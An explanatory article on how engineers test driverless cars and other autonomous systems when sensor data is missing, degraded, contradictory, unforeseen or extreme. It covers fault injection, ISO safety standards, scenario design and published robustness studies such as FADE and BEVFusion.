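# Testing autonomous systems with missing, contradictory, unforeseen or extreme information

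## What is being tested, and the kinds of bad information

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions from what it senses, without a person approving each one. Driverless cars are the most familiar kind, but software agents that carry out tasks on a computer and some aircraft controllers also qualify. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, call most factory robots automated rather than autonomous, because the people who run the factory control the surroundings so strictly that they can predict every decision. The makers of a driverless car don't have that control. Lenses get dirty, cables work loose, two sensors give readings that cannot both be right, and eventually something appears on the road that nobody planned for. Engineers therefore create these conditions on purpose, in simulators, on test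 tracks and sometimes on public roads, to find out whether the system stays safe.

### From sensing to action

A driverless car, for example, may be about to turn right at a city junction while a cyclist comes up on its right, meaning to ride straight on. The car's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw readings. Perception software interprets these as objects with positions and speeds, in this case one cyclist 6 metres back, moving at 5 metres per second. A planner compares turning now with waiting, and selects waiting. Control software then sets the brakes and steering to hold the car where it is. The International Organization for Standardization's glossary, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Vocabulary* (2022), includes the same chain.

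Sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting form a loop, because each action changes what the sensors pick up next. If the car creeps forward, the cyclist leaves one camera's view and enters another's. A closed-loop test preserves this effect, but an open-loop test replays a fixed recording, so if the recorded car waited, the test can't show what the cyclist would have done if the car had turned. Errors also pass from one stage to the next. If the perception software misses the cyclist, even a planner with no defects will turn across the cyclist's path.

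### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements are the right ones. Suppose engineers require a car to give way, before turning right, to any cyclist within 10 metres behind it on that side. If the car does so in ten thousand simulated turns, that is decent evidence that it meets the requirement. But the requirement is wrong, because a cyclist coming downhill at 14 metres per second covers 28 metres in two seconds. A car that starts its turn with that cyclist 28 metres back meets the requirement and can easily be across the lane when the bicycle arrives.

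Verification alone is hard. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a rule to stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. Engineers can check the perception, the decision and the braking separately, but each is described in different terms (pixels, plans, brake force), and showing that together they satisfy the rule takes further work.

### Five conditions, and how to judge the response

A tester has to distinguish several ways information can go wrong in this loop. The five examples below are invented and all happen at the same junction.

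| Condition | What it means | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Information that the system relies on does not arrive | The cable to the right-hand camera works loose and the images stop |
| Degraded | Information arrives, but blurred, noisy, coarse or late | Road spray covers the lens and the cyclist shows up as a grey smear |
| Contradictory | Two sources give readings that cannot both be true | Lidar readings show an object beside the car, while the camera software reports an empty lane |
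| Unforeseen | The readings are accurate, but nothing in the design or the training data resembles what they show | The cyclist is towing a canoe on a home-made trailer |
| Valid but extreme | The readings are accurate and of a familiar kind, with values at or past the edge of what the designers expected | The cyclist is coming downhill at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h |

*Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) divides the problem more coarsely, into incomplete evidence (hidden objects, future events), incomplete knowledge (objects missing from the training data) and incomplete reliability (sensors that degrade or disagree). Grouping degradation with disagreement makes sense when designing perception software, but a tester needs to separate them because they call for different tests and, more importantly, different test oracles (the rules that decide whether the observed behaviour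 was correct).

Missing information is the easiest kind to create in a test. The tester can simply cut the camera feed in the middle of a drive. This is a form of fault injection, the deliberate removal, delay or corruption of data or components. The oracle, or pass/fail criterion, must cover more than collisions. A car that completes a turn without the camera feed should fail even if it hit nobody because the lane happened to be empty. A sensible rule requires the software to register the loss within a set time and the car to slow or stop before it needs the missing view.

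Degradation varies in degree, so the tester raises it in steps and the oracle needs a threshold, which is hard to choose. *When and How Severely* (2026), which studies driving planners that use a vision-language-action model (one network that turns images and text into driving actions), reports that a single noise limit across six driving scenarios was needlessly strict for four of them. It proposes a pass rule that requires the noise to stay at or below a limit specific to the scenario and the share of high-severity errors to stay within a fixed maximum. The second requirement matters because two kinds of noise can cause the same average error in the planned path while one produces mostly trivial errors and the other mostly dangerous ones.

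To test a system with contradictory information, the tester has to know which source is right, and this is easier in simulation. According to CCAM Taxonomy, an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, only a simulated scene can be complete, because a real one is always incomplete, uncertain and observed from a particular point of view. The tester should also run the test with the camera wrong and then with the lidar wrong, since a car that ignores its camera would pass every test in which only the camera is wrong.

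Unforeseen information is hard to test because anything a tester writes into a test plan, such as a canoe on a trailer, has been foreseen. Testers can instead withhold a class of objects from the training data and present it later, or let a program search for situations that nobody listed. Either way, there may be no agreed right answer to compare with, and Leahy and colleagues count defining "correct" behaviour in such cases as a separate challenge. Testers usually have to base the oracle on general rules, such as keeping clear of any solid object, or on whether the car switched to its fallback, the behaviour reserved for when it can no longer rely on its information or components.

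When information is extreme but valid, an oracle may fail a car for a collision it could not have avoided. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It covers 3 metres before braking starts and 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 metres while braking, 9.25 metres in all. If the tester sends a cyclist across its path 8 metres ahead, no planner can prevent a collision by braking alone, so the rule "any collision is a failure" would fail every car. A better oracle calculates the lowest achievable impact speed and fails a car that hits the cyclist faster than that. Here the car has 5 metres left for braking, which slows it to √(100 − 2 × 8 × 5), or about 4.5 metres per second.

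*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) calls this error false rejection and argues that most methods built around critical situations commit it. It also describes the opposite error, false acceptance, in which the oracle is so loose that a pass means little. In its example, a car reaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive straight through. The car passes the test, but the result doesn't show whether it drives carefully or recklessly, because the test never required it to change what it was doing.

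### Faults and functional insufficiencies

The five conditions describe bad information but not its cause. The car industry splits its safety standards by cause. A fault is a defect or breakdown in a component, and ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, covers hazards that arise from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. CCAM Taxonomy's *Fault* (2025) includes permanent, intermittent and transient faults, in hardware or software. A loose cable tends to cut out and come back, so a tester who only disconnects the camera permanently will not discover what the software does when the images return three seconds later.

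A functional insufficiency is a limit of the design that causes harm although nothing is broken. It falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), published in 2022. The standard lists among the causes an inability to perceive the surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness to varied sensor input. Some of its examples are mundane, such as the optical properties of the windscreen in front of a camera, or a mounting point where vibration makes a sensor's output noisy.

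A fault in the system and a condition in its surroundings can produce the same bad reading. A car may not see a cyclist because a camera has failed or because a parked van is in the way. Noise in the image may come from a failing chip or from low sun. Most unforeseen and extreme conditions involve no fault, so even thorough fault injection leaves them untested.

ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies, such as a program's failure to detect some cyclists, could be classed as systematic faults, but for practical reasons it covers them in a separate standard, ISO 21448. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. Perception software that runs exactly as its designers intended, but misses a cyclist carrying a canoe, has not departed from its intended function. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation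 Features* (2026) describes the gap this can leave. An analysis under ISO 26262 may rate a perception module "quality management", which carries no special safety requirements, and the module can still misidentify objects and create a hazard while all its hardware works. Deliberate attacks, such as a forged signal, are covered by a third standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

### Where the system should work, and what it should face there

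Neither standard is much use until somebody has written down the conditions the engineers designed the system for. These conditions (places, weather, speeds, times) are its operational design domain. For the car at the junction, the domain might be the mapped streets of one district, at up to 50 km/h, in any weather except snow. The domain sets out what may occur but not how often. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations a system meets in real use.

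The test oracle also depends on the operational design domain. Inside the domain, the car has to make the turn safely, but if snow starts to fall, it has to recognise that it has left the domain and fall back. Hazard analysis has to cover conditions outside the domain too. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that ISO 21448 explicitly extends the analysis that far.

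Within the domain, testers put the system through scenarios, which are sequences of events, and describe each scenario at four levels of detail. *SceML* (2021), a paper on a graphical tool for building scenarios, describes a right turn like the one above at three of these levels. The abstract level here is invented.

| Level | Form | The right turn |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Plain language, for people | At an urban junction the car turns right while a bicycle crosses the street |
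| Abstract | Formal constraints that a program can read | Any junction with a right turn; the two paths cross; car and bicycle reach the crossing point within 2 seconds of each other |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Lane width 2.5–3.5 m; car 1.0–2.0 m/s; bicycle 0.8–1.2 m/s |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Lane width 3.0 m; car 1.3 m/s; bicycle 1.0 m/s |

The number of concrete scenarios grows quickly with each added parameter. In steps of 0.1, the logical scenario yields 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 concrete ones. A fourth parameter with eleven values, such as the bicycle's starting distance, raises that to 6,655. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of the documentation for the scenario language OpenSCENARIO, warns that a logical scenario can include cases that break the laws of motion. For example, a vehicle that holds 5 km/h for 2 seconds covers 2.8 metres, so a scenario that lets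 speed, time and distance vary independently will contain impossible combinations. An abstract scenario can exclude these by stating how the quantities depend on each other.

Even "concrete" is ambiguous. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of description. One is a specification, written before the run, that fixes the starting scene and leaves models of the vehicles and people to generate the movement. The other describes everyone's movement in full, from start to finish. A closed-loop test has to begin from the specification, because the full description would already contain the choices being tested. A scenario also doesn't include a way to judge the result. The standard ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) sets out how to extend a scenario into a test case, which must include expected results.

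### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios in the operational design domain by two properties: whether the engineers know about them, and whether they can lead the system into hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the resulting areas:

- Area 1: known and not hazardous
- Area 2: known and hazardous
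- Area 3: unknown and hazardous
- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. The towed canoe is in area 3 until someone thinks of it. It moves to area 2 once a test or a near miss reveals it, and to area 1 once engineers have retrained the perception software, or restricted where the car may drive, and shown that the remaining risk is acceptable. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a program that automates the discovery step. The program writes scenario layouts as data files and runs them in the Unity-3D simulator. If the navigation software breaks a safety boundary, the program flags the layout as an area 3 find. Engineers can then rerun the same file while they work on a fix.

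When such a search succeeds, area 2 grows, at least for a while, which is progress. Area 3 is harder to track because nobody can count what is in it. A search that finds nothing may mean that few hazards remain or that the search was poor. The standard therefore treats the two areas differently. The withdrawn 2019 edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), used the heading "verification" for its clause on area 2 and "validation" for its clause on area 3. The 2022 edition refers to evaluating known and unknown scenarios. According to Betschinske and colleagues' summary, engineers check the sensing, the planning and the whole vehicle against known scenarios, which they can specify. For unknown scenarios, the recommended methods include exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests, and the result has to meet an acceptance criterion, which is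 a stated limit on the remaining risk.

Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example of an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for nothing and may cause a rear-end collision. The criterion requires unintended braking to be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions human drivers cause. If all vehicles drive a total of *M* kilometres a year and have *A* such collisions, the average distance between collisions is *B* = *M*/*A*. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, *B* is 2 million kilometres, and the system may brake without cause at most once in that distance. This is strict in one respect, because most needless braking doesn't lead to a crash. The criterion works as an oracle for a whole fleet rather than for a single test, and it applies even when nobody can predict what will trigger the braking.

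## Testing with missing or degraded sensor data

To test how a car drives when a camera fails, engineers disable the camera on a working car, usually in software, and compare its driving with and without the camera. This method is called fault injection. The same tools can also degrade data, because a program that can blank an image can blur it or paint rain on it. As a result, toolmakers tend to use the word "fault" loosely. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) count rain and fog as environmental faults, but acknowledge that ISO's strict definition would exclude them.

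### One test, step by step

Engineers first need a fault model, a rule that specifies exactly what happens to the data. "The right-hand camera fails" is too vague to program, so the rule might be that every image from that camera turns black. Possenti and colleagues have published a toolkit with 94 such rules (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each with four levels of severity.

The effect of a fault also depends on when it starts. A camera failure may do no harm while the car waits at a red light, but one second into a turn it can hide a cyclist. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) reports measurements from a simulated engine-control system. A delay in the accelerator-pedal signal was harmless during the first 120 seconds of the drive, but between 175 and 375 seconds it pushed the engine speed far enough off to violate the safety requirements, so a test that injected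 the fault only at the start would have missed the violation.

The length of a gap in sensor data also matters, because driving software has many time limits. *ADPerf* (2025) describes a case in which dropped frames made a car freeze. The tracking software discarded an obstacle after more than a second without detections. When detections resumed, it treated the obstacle as new, with no past positions, and so predicted its path badly. The mismatches between prediction and observation triggered constant replanning, and the car stopped moving. A gap of 0.8 seconds would not have exceeded the limit, so testers want gaps both shorter and longer than any such limit. They also want good data after each gap, since the trouble here began when detections resumed. The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues schedules faults in bursts, with clean frames before and after.

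Finally, the engineers choose a driving situation and run it twice, once with healthy sensors and once with the right-hand camera black. Suppose the car waits at the junction for a cyclist to pass in the first run, but turns and hits the cyclist in the second. If everything else stayed the same (traffic, weather, the simulator's random numbers), the black camera caused the difference. If the car hits the cyclist in both runs, the test shows a planning problem but reveals nothing about the camera. If the car waits in both runs, the result is harder to interpret. The car may have coped without the camera, or the camera may have had nothing relevant in view at that moment, so testers should check that the fault at least changed the perception software's output.

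### Blank, frozen, late and wrong

A camera can fail in several ways, which need separate tests. In this invented example, a cyclist is 20 metres behind the car and approaching at 5 metres per second when the right-hand camera develops a fault. Three seconds later, the bicycle's actual distance from the car is 5 metres.

| Fault | What the software receives | Where the cyclist appears after 3 seconds | What could reveal the fault |
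|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | No image, or a black one | Nowhere | The missing message, or the uniform picture |
| Frozen | The last good image, repeated | 20 m back | Nothing in the picture moves |
| Delayed by 1 second | Good images, one second old | 10 m back | The time stamp, if it records when the camera took the picture |
| Plausible but wrong (camera turned by 2°) | Sharp, current images from a slightly wrong angle | 5 m back, about 17 cm to one side | A comparison with another sensor or a map |

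Blank sensor output is the easiest fault to detect, but a simple timer that catches a missing message will not catch a black image that arrives on time and in the right format. Perception software may process that image as a scene with no objects in it.

The timer also fails to detect a frozen image. Software can check whether the picture changes, but a healthy camera also sends the same picture repeatedly at a red light with no traffic. Freezing the camera there will not show whether the check works, so the test needs a scene with movement.

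If the data has an accurate time stamp, the software can correct for a delay by moving the cyclist's estimated position forward 5 metres. Many systems also discard data that arrives too late. *FaultGene* (2026), which tests driving computers on a bench connected to a simulator, treats any delay beyond the perception model's tolerance as a dropped frame. If a tester raises the delay in steps, the late data will therefore become missing data at some point, and the car may well behave better past that point than just before it.

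The hardest fault to detect is a wrong but plausible value, because no single image looks faulty. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the alignment of sensors on working vehicles drifted by 0.5° to 2°. This shifts the measured position of an object 30 metres away sideways by 26 to 105 centimetres, and a metre is enough to move a cyclist from the cycle lane into the car's lane. Detecting the error requires a second source of data, which leads to the problem of working sensors that disagree. Wrong values can also originate in the processors. *FaultGene* also flips single bits there and lets the errors spread through later calculations.

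A statement that a car "tolerates camera loss" is therefore incomplete until it specifies the kind of loss.

### Six sensors, 4,096 combinations

Sensors can also fail together. Suppose a car has six sensors, each of which can be working, blank, frozen or wrong. That gives 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, and adding "delayed" as a fifth state gives 15,625. At two minutes per run, simulating the 4,096 combinations would take almost six days, and that would cover only one driving situation, one onset time and one level of severity.

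Pairwise testing reduces the number of runs by assuming that most failures need only one or two things to go wrong. The tester looks for a small set of runs, called a covering array, in which every pair of sensors takes every combination of states at least once. Six sensors form 15 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of states, so the array has to cover 240 combinations. A single run covers 15 of them, one for each pair of sensors, so at least 240/15 = 16 runs are necessary. No set of 16 runs covers all 240, but known arrays do so with about 20.

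Cutting the test from 4,096 runs to 20 can miss failures that involve three or more sensors. If the car loses the cyclist only when the right-hand camera, a radar and the lidar are all blank, a pairwise array may never include that case. There are 20 ways to choose three sensors from six and 64 combinations of states for each choice, which makes 1,280 combinations. Each run contains 20 of them, so 20 runs can contain at most 400, less than a third.

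Covering arrays have another weakness when used for sensor faults. Each state appears about equally often, and three of the four states are faulty, so an average run has 4.5 faulty sensors out of six. Any well-designed car will stop at once and pass, but the run doesn't show how it would have handled a blank front camera and a frozen radar with everything else working. For sensor faults, it makes more sense to list the small combinations directly: one run with no fault, 18 with one fault and 135 with two, for a total of 154. Covering arrays suit parameters that always have some ordinary value, such as weather, road type, speed and time of onset.

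Engineers also need to add combinations of failures that share a cause. One failed power supply can blank three cameras together, and a hailstorm can affect more than two sensors at once. Neither the 154 runs nor the covering array is sure to include such cases, which are more likely than three unrelated failures in the same minute.

### AVFI and DriveFI

Much of the early work on this kind of testing came from one group at the University of Illinois. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) injected faults into a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A single neural network steered the car using one front camera. The tool could corrupt sensor data, simulate hardware errors, add noise to the network's parameters, and delay or drop data between components. It measured driving rather than image recognition, using traffic violations per kilometre and the share of trips the car completed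 in time.

Delaying the network's commands gave the clearest results, with violations rising steeply as the delay grew. The simulator ran at 15 frames per second, so a 30-frame delay lasted two seconds. At 10 metres per second, a car travels 20 metres before a command delayed that long takes effect. The network was simple by current standards, so the figures themselves have little bearing on present cars.

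*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes DriveFI, which uses machine learning to pick out the situations and faults that most affect safety. In tests on driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu, DriveFI found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random fault injection found none.

DriveFI selected faults for their effect, so its count of 561 is not a failure rate. The count of zero from random injection is weak evidence of safety, because if one injection in a million is dangerous, a tester who makes 100,000 random injections has about a 90% chance of finding no dangerous ones.

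### FADE

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo combines camera and lidar data and already runs in commercial services. The researchers' tool, FADE, has 16 fault models for cameras and 8 for lidar. Seven of the camera models and four of the lidar models are "active", meaning they cover damage or malfunction in the sensor itself, such as a cracked lens or a lidar knocked out of alignment by a bumpy road. The others are "passive" and cover effects of the surroundings, such as rain, mist, glare or a plastic bag over the lens.

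Each model has parameters that set how bad the fault is. For instance, FADE replaces the brightness of each pixel inside a rain streak with *t* × (original brightness) + (1 − *t*) × (random noise), where *t* is the transparency of the streak. With *t* = 0.6, an original brightness of 200 and a noise value of 50, the pixel becomes 140. The length and angle of the streaks vary too.

Trying every setting would take too long, so FADE uses a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds new settings from the best earlier ones. In each scenario it starts with a few random versions of a fault, drives Apollo through the scenario with each version and scores the result on two measures:

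- Added risk is the shortest time to collision in the healthy run minus the shortest in the faulty run. If these are 4.0 and 1.5 seconds, the score is 2.5.
- Deviation is the distance between the positions of the faulty car and the healthy car, summed over the drive.

FADE keeps the best four versions, swaps and randomly alters their parameters to produce the next generation, and stops once the top four have stayed the same for three generations.

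FADE also checks both the healthy and faulty runs against a set of rules: Apollo must avoid collisions, not obstruct other road users, obey speed limits and red lights, and reach its destination. FADE attributes a violation to the fault only if the faulty run breaks one of these rules and the healthy run breaks none. It counts a fault as able to cause violations in a scenario only if more than five versions have such violations.

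If the simulator varies from run to run, a single run without a fault is weak evidence that the fault caused any later violations. Suppose Apollo fails a scenario one time in twenty without a fault. It will probably pass the single fault-free run, and a search that tries 120 versions of a harmless fault will then produce about six violations by chance. The results suggest that this rarely happened. Mist on the camera lens led to an average of only 0.2 violations in 100 scenarios, and chance failures would have raised that figure too.

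Tian and colleagues generated 100 scenarios for each fault and repeated the whole experiment ten times. Apollo handled camera faults far better than lidar faults, even when the cause was the same.

| Condition | Camera: average violations | Lidar: average violations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Rain or snow on the sensor | 10.2 (rain), 22.6 (snow) | 85.8 |

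Apollo takes its distances from the lidar, so a tilted lidar puts every obstacle in the wrong place, and the camera can't correct the error. A tilted camera matters much less because the lidar still locates obstacles correctly. About half the camera faults, including dust and dirt inside the lens, caused few or no violations. The worst camera fault was a broken lens, at 34.2.

Shifted colours caused 9.4, all at traffic lights. When the image turned reddish, Apollo misclassified a green light as red and held up the traffic behind it. When the image turned yellowish, Apollo misclassified a yellow light as green and drove on.

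FADE injects two faults together only if they share a cause. Strong light, for example, can blind the camera and the lidar at once. Neither sensor can then compensate for the other, and Tian and colleagues found considerably more violations. Tilting and shifting both sensors, as a bumpy road might, led to an average of 95.9 violations, hardly more than the tilted lidar alone caused.

To check whether the genetic search was useful, Tian and colleagues replaced it with random settings. Random sampling still identified every type of lidar fault that could cause violations, but it found fewer violations for each type and missed some of the critical camera faults. Random injection can therefore be more effective than it was in the DriveFI experiment.

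FADE's violation counts are hard to interpret as a measure of danger because FADE counts any failure to reach the destination as a violation. A car that detects its tilted lidar and pulls over safely therefore adds to the count, even if its designers intended it to pull over. The published totals combine all four kinds of violation, so the 95 violations for a tilted lidar may include both crashes and safe stops.

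Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the failures on a real vehicle running Apollo. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted and shifted the lidar, and shone a powerful torch at both sensors. They used cardboard boxes to represent other road users. For each fault, they selected ten violations from the simulations, in five rounds. On average, the real car reproduced 60% of the violations with the paper, 62% with the confetti, 82% with the tilted lidar, 80% with the shifted lidar and 92% with the strong light.

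That is decent evidence that the simulated failures were mostly real. But the physical tests included only faults that had caused many violations in simulation, so they could not reveal faults that look harmless in simulation but are dangerous on the road. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tests a real car with a longer list of camera and lidar disturbances, and is relevant to how far simulated results apply to real driving.

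### Removing a camera or the lidar from perception

Many researchers test only the perception software, on recordings, because driving a simulated car through thousands of scenarios takes a lot of computing. Most use nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second drives in Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras and a lidar. They delete one sensor's data and measure how well the software still locates objects. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is averaged over ten classes, such as cars and pedestrians. It rises when the software finds more of the real objects and falls when the software reports objects that aren't there.

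The table gives results for complete removal of a sensor's data. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) measured BEVFusion, a widely used detector that merges camera and lidar data into one overhead map, and Grace-BEV, their modification of it. The figures for SB-BEVFusion and UniBEV come from *SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026). Percentages show the share of the full score that remains.

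| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar removed | Cameras removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 (0%) | 56.2 (84%) |
| Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 (48%) | 63.6 (93%) |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 20.0 (30%) | 64.5 (96%) |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 (55%) | 58.2 (91%) |

More than one laboratory has found that BEVFusion collapses without lidar, with Essl and colleagues measuring 1.1 for the same detector. All six cameras still work in this test, but the network has learned to depend on the lidar's distances. When the lidar half of the merged map is empty, the rest of the network can't use the camera half.

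Sensors often cut out only briefly. In *ModalPatch*, Li, Ma and Li (2026) dropped camera and lidar data independently at random, so at a 50% drop rate both were missing a quarter of the time. They also tested an add-on, also called ModalPatch, that predicts the missing data from up to six earlier frames.

| Detector | mAP with nothing dropped | Retained at 10% drop rate | At 30% | At 50% | At 50% with ModalPatch |
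|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 93% | 76% | 55% | 72% |
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 88% | 63% | 40% | 46% |
| CMT | 70.1 | 86% | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 88% | 63% | 39% | 62% |

These figures describe brief sensor dropouts rather than sustained failure. At a 10% drop rate, the chance that the lidar is missing for four time steps in a row is one in 10,000, but a loose connector can easily stay loose for a minute. Prediction from earlier frames also works best when the gap is short.

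The retained share also depends on which score is used. By the nuScenes detection score, which also counts errors in position, size and speed, CMT keeps 69% at a 50% drop rate instead of 39%. A detector can also retain a high share of a low score. DETR3D, a camera-only detector in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, scores 34.3, and its score doesn't fall when the lidar fails.

Published scores for the same detector without lidar can differ widely. For CMT on nuScenes, Zhang and colleagues list 37.8 mAP, while Li, Ma and Li list 0.26. Li, Ma and Li replaced the missing data with zeros, and the two groups may have used differently trained copies of the detector. Either could explain the gap, which is far larger than the improvements that most of these papers report.

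### Training with randomly dropped sensors

The standard remedy is to remove sensors during training too. In Zhang and colleagues' version of sensor dropout, half the training examples contain both camera images and lidar data, a quarter contain only camera images, and a quarter contain only lidar data. The network can no longer rely on lidar alone, because a quarter of the examples have none.

Training with sensor dropout can reduce a model's performance when used on its own. When Zhang and colleagues trained BEVFusion with dropout and changed nothing else, its score without lidar rose from 0.0 to 12.1, but its score with both sensors fell from 66.9 to 56.1. Its score without cameras also fell, from 56.2 to 44.1, although the training had included examples without camera data.

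Grace-BEV avoids the loss by training in stages. The camera branch first learns to detect objects by itself. The engineers then freeze the camera and lidar branches and train only the parts that combine them, with sensors dropping out at random. Finally, they make small adjustments to the whole network. Without lidar, the staged version scored 32.8, compared with 4.8 for a version trained all together from the start. A camera-only detector from the first stage scored 32.6, so when lidar is lost, the method restores roughly the performance of the cameras alone.

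The benefit also depends on which losses the training included. When Zhang and colleagues simulated camera loss but not lidar loss in training, the score under lidar loss was 5.2. Testers should not assume that a network trained only with blank sensors can also handle frozen or misaligned ones.

### Why a good detection score doesn't mean safe driving

SB-BEVFusion retains 96% of its nuScenes score without cameras, but the test's ten object classes do not include traffic lights. Lidar doesn't register the colour of a light, so a car relying on lidar alone could not tell red from green. In closed-loop tests for *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that their lidar-only car frequently ran red lights as a result.

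The score also does not reflect which objects the software misses. Within a class, a parked car at 40 metres counts as much as one braking directly ahead. Two detectors that each miss ten cars out of a hundred can have the same score even if one misses the ten farthest and the other misses the ten nearest. Because the recordings are fixed, a missed object cannot cause a collision during the test.

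Tao and colleagues measured driving performance on 36 simulated routes in CARLA, with the sensors damaged for the whole route. Their driving score is the percentage of the route completed times a multiplier that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. TransFuser, an established network that merges camera and lidar data, scored 32.1 with a damaged camera, 36.4 with a damaged lidar and 24.5 with both. Their own network, which estimates which parts of each sensor's data are damaged and gives those parts less weight, scored 42.6, 44.9 and 38.2. Both networks scored lower with a damaged camera than with a damaged lidar, the reverse of the detection results, but this difference is uncertain because scores varied by about seven points between runs.

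With a damaged camera, the new network completed 91% of its routes on average, but it broke rules on the way, which gave it a multiplier of 0.51. The score rewards continuing to drive, even where a cautious design would have stopped. The comparison includes no runs with undamaged sensors, so it shows which network performs better with damage but not how much the damage reduced either network's performance.

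The network was also poor at detecting shifted colours. Its estimate of damage rose to only 1.1 times the normal level when the colours shifted, compared with 37.5 times when the camera image was lost completely. Tao and colleagues say further tests are needed to show whether this affects driving. In the FADE experiments, shifted colours made Apollo misread traffic lights.

Tests on real machines are rarer and usually short. In *MAMMOTH*, Kotian, Subramanyan and Sundaram (2026) switched off sensors one at a time on an off-road robot that moves at about 0.8 metres per second and had been trained with random sensor dropout. By day, collisions rose from 0.7 a minute with all sensors to 1.2 without lidar and 1.1 without the colour camera. At night, collisions fell from 0.8 a minute to 0.5 without the thermal camera, but the drop could be due to chance. Each test lasted only 12 minutes, so the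 robot had six collisions when about ten would be expected, and chance alone would produce a result that low about one time in six. The rate of poor terrain choices and operator takeovers also rose from 0.75 to 1.25 with the thermal camera off.

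## Testing with contradictory information

When a misaligned camera's readings conflict with another sensor's, the software must still decide how to drive. It can average the readings, reject one, take a vote among three sensors, or learn how much to trust each. These methods fail in different ways, so testers need to know which one a system uses before they choose a conflict to stage.

### Averaging two readings

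Suppose a camera puts the vehicle ahead at 40 metres and a radar puts it at 30. The camera's errors have a standard deviation of 2 metres and the radar's have one of 1 metre. The usual way to combine such readings is inverse-variance weighting, in which each reading counts in proportion to one divided by its variance (the square of the standard deviation). The camera gets a weight of 1/4 and the radar a weight of 1:

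(40 × 0.25 + 30 × 1) / (0.25 + 1) = 32 metres

If both sensors are healthy, no other weighted average has a smaller typical error. The combined variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, which gives a standard deviation of 0.9 metres. But that calculation doesn't include the gap between the readings, so the software reports the same standard deviation whether the sensors agree exactly or differ by 10 metres.

In this case the estimate of 32 metres is 2 metres too long if the radar is right and 8 metres too short if the camera is right. Both sensors could also be right. The radar may have detected a motorcycle at 30 metres and the camera software a van at 40, with nothing at 32 metres.

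A consistency test catches the problem before the software averages the readings. When both sensors are healthy, the difference between their readings has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. The software squares the actual difference and divides it by that variance, which gives 10²/5 = 20. Healthy sensors score below 3.84 in 95% of comparisons, so a score of 20 indicates a conflict. The test flags any gap of more than √(3.84 × 5), or about 4.4 metres.

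At a threshold of 3.84, one healthy comparison in 20 raises a false alarm, or one every second for software that makes 20 comparisons a second. Reducing false alarms to one in a million comparisons would require a threshold of 23.9, and the 10-metre conflict would then go undetected. Designers can instead keep the low threshold and have the software raise an alarm only after several failures in a row. If errors were independent from one comparison to the next, five failures in a row would occur by chance about once in 45 hours, and waiting for them would delay the alarm by a quarter of a second. Real errors tend to persist, so false alarms would be more common than that, and the software would still miss any conflict that lasted less than a quarter of a second.

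To test this arrangement, engineers add a constant error to one sensor and raise it in steps. They record when the software flags the conflict and how wrong the combined distance becomes before then. A single comparison misses an error of 4 metres more than half the time. That error shifts the combined distance by only 0.8 metres if it is in the camera, which has a fifth of the total weight, but by 3.2 metres if it is in the radar, which has four fifths because it is more accurate.

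The test also depends on the standard deviations the software uses. If fog makes the camera less accurate and the software raises the camera's standard deviation from 2 metres to 6, the score falls to 100/37 = 2.7, so the readings no longer conflict, and the combined distance is a sensible 30.3 metres. If low sun dazzles the camera but the software still uses 2 metres, it gives a bad reading too much weight. Testers should therefore degrade the image and check that the standard deviation rises with the actual error.

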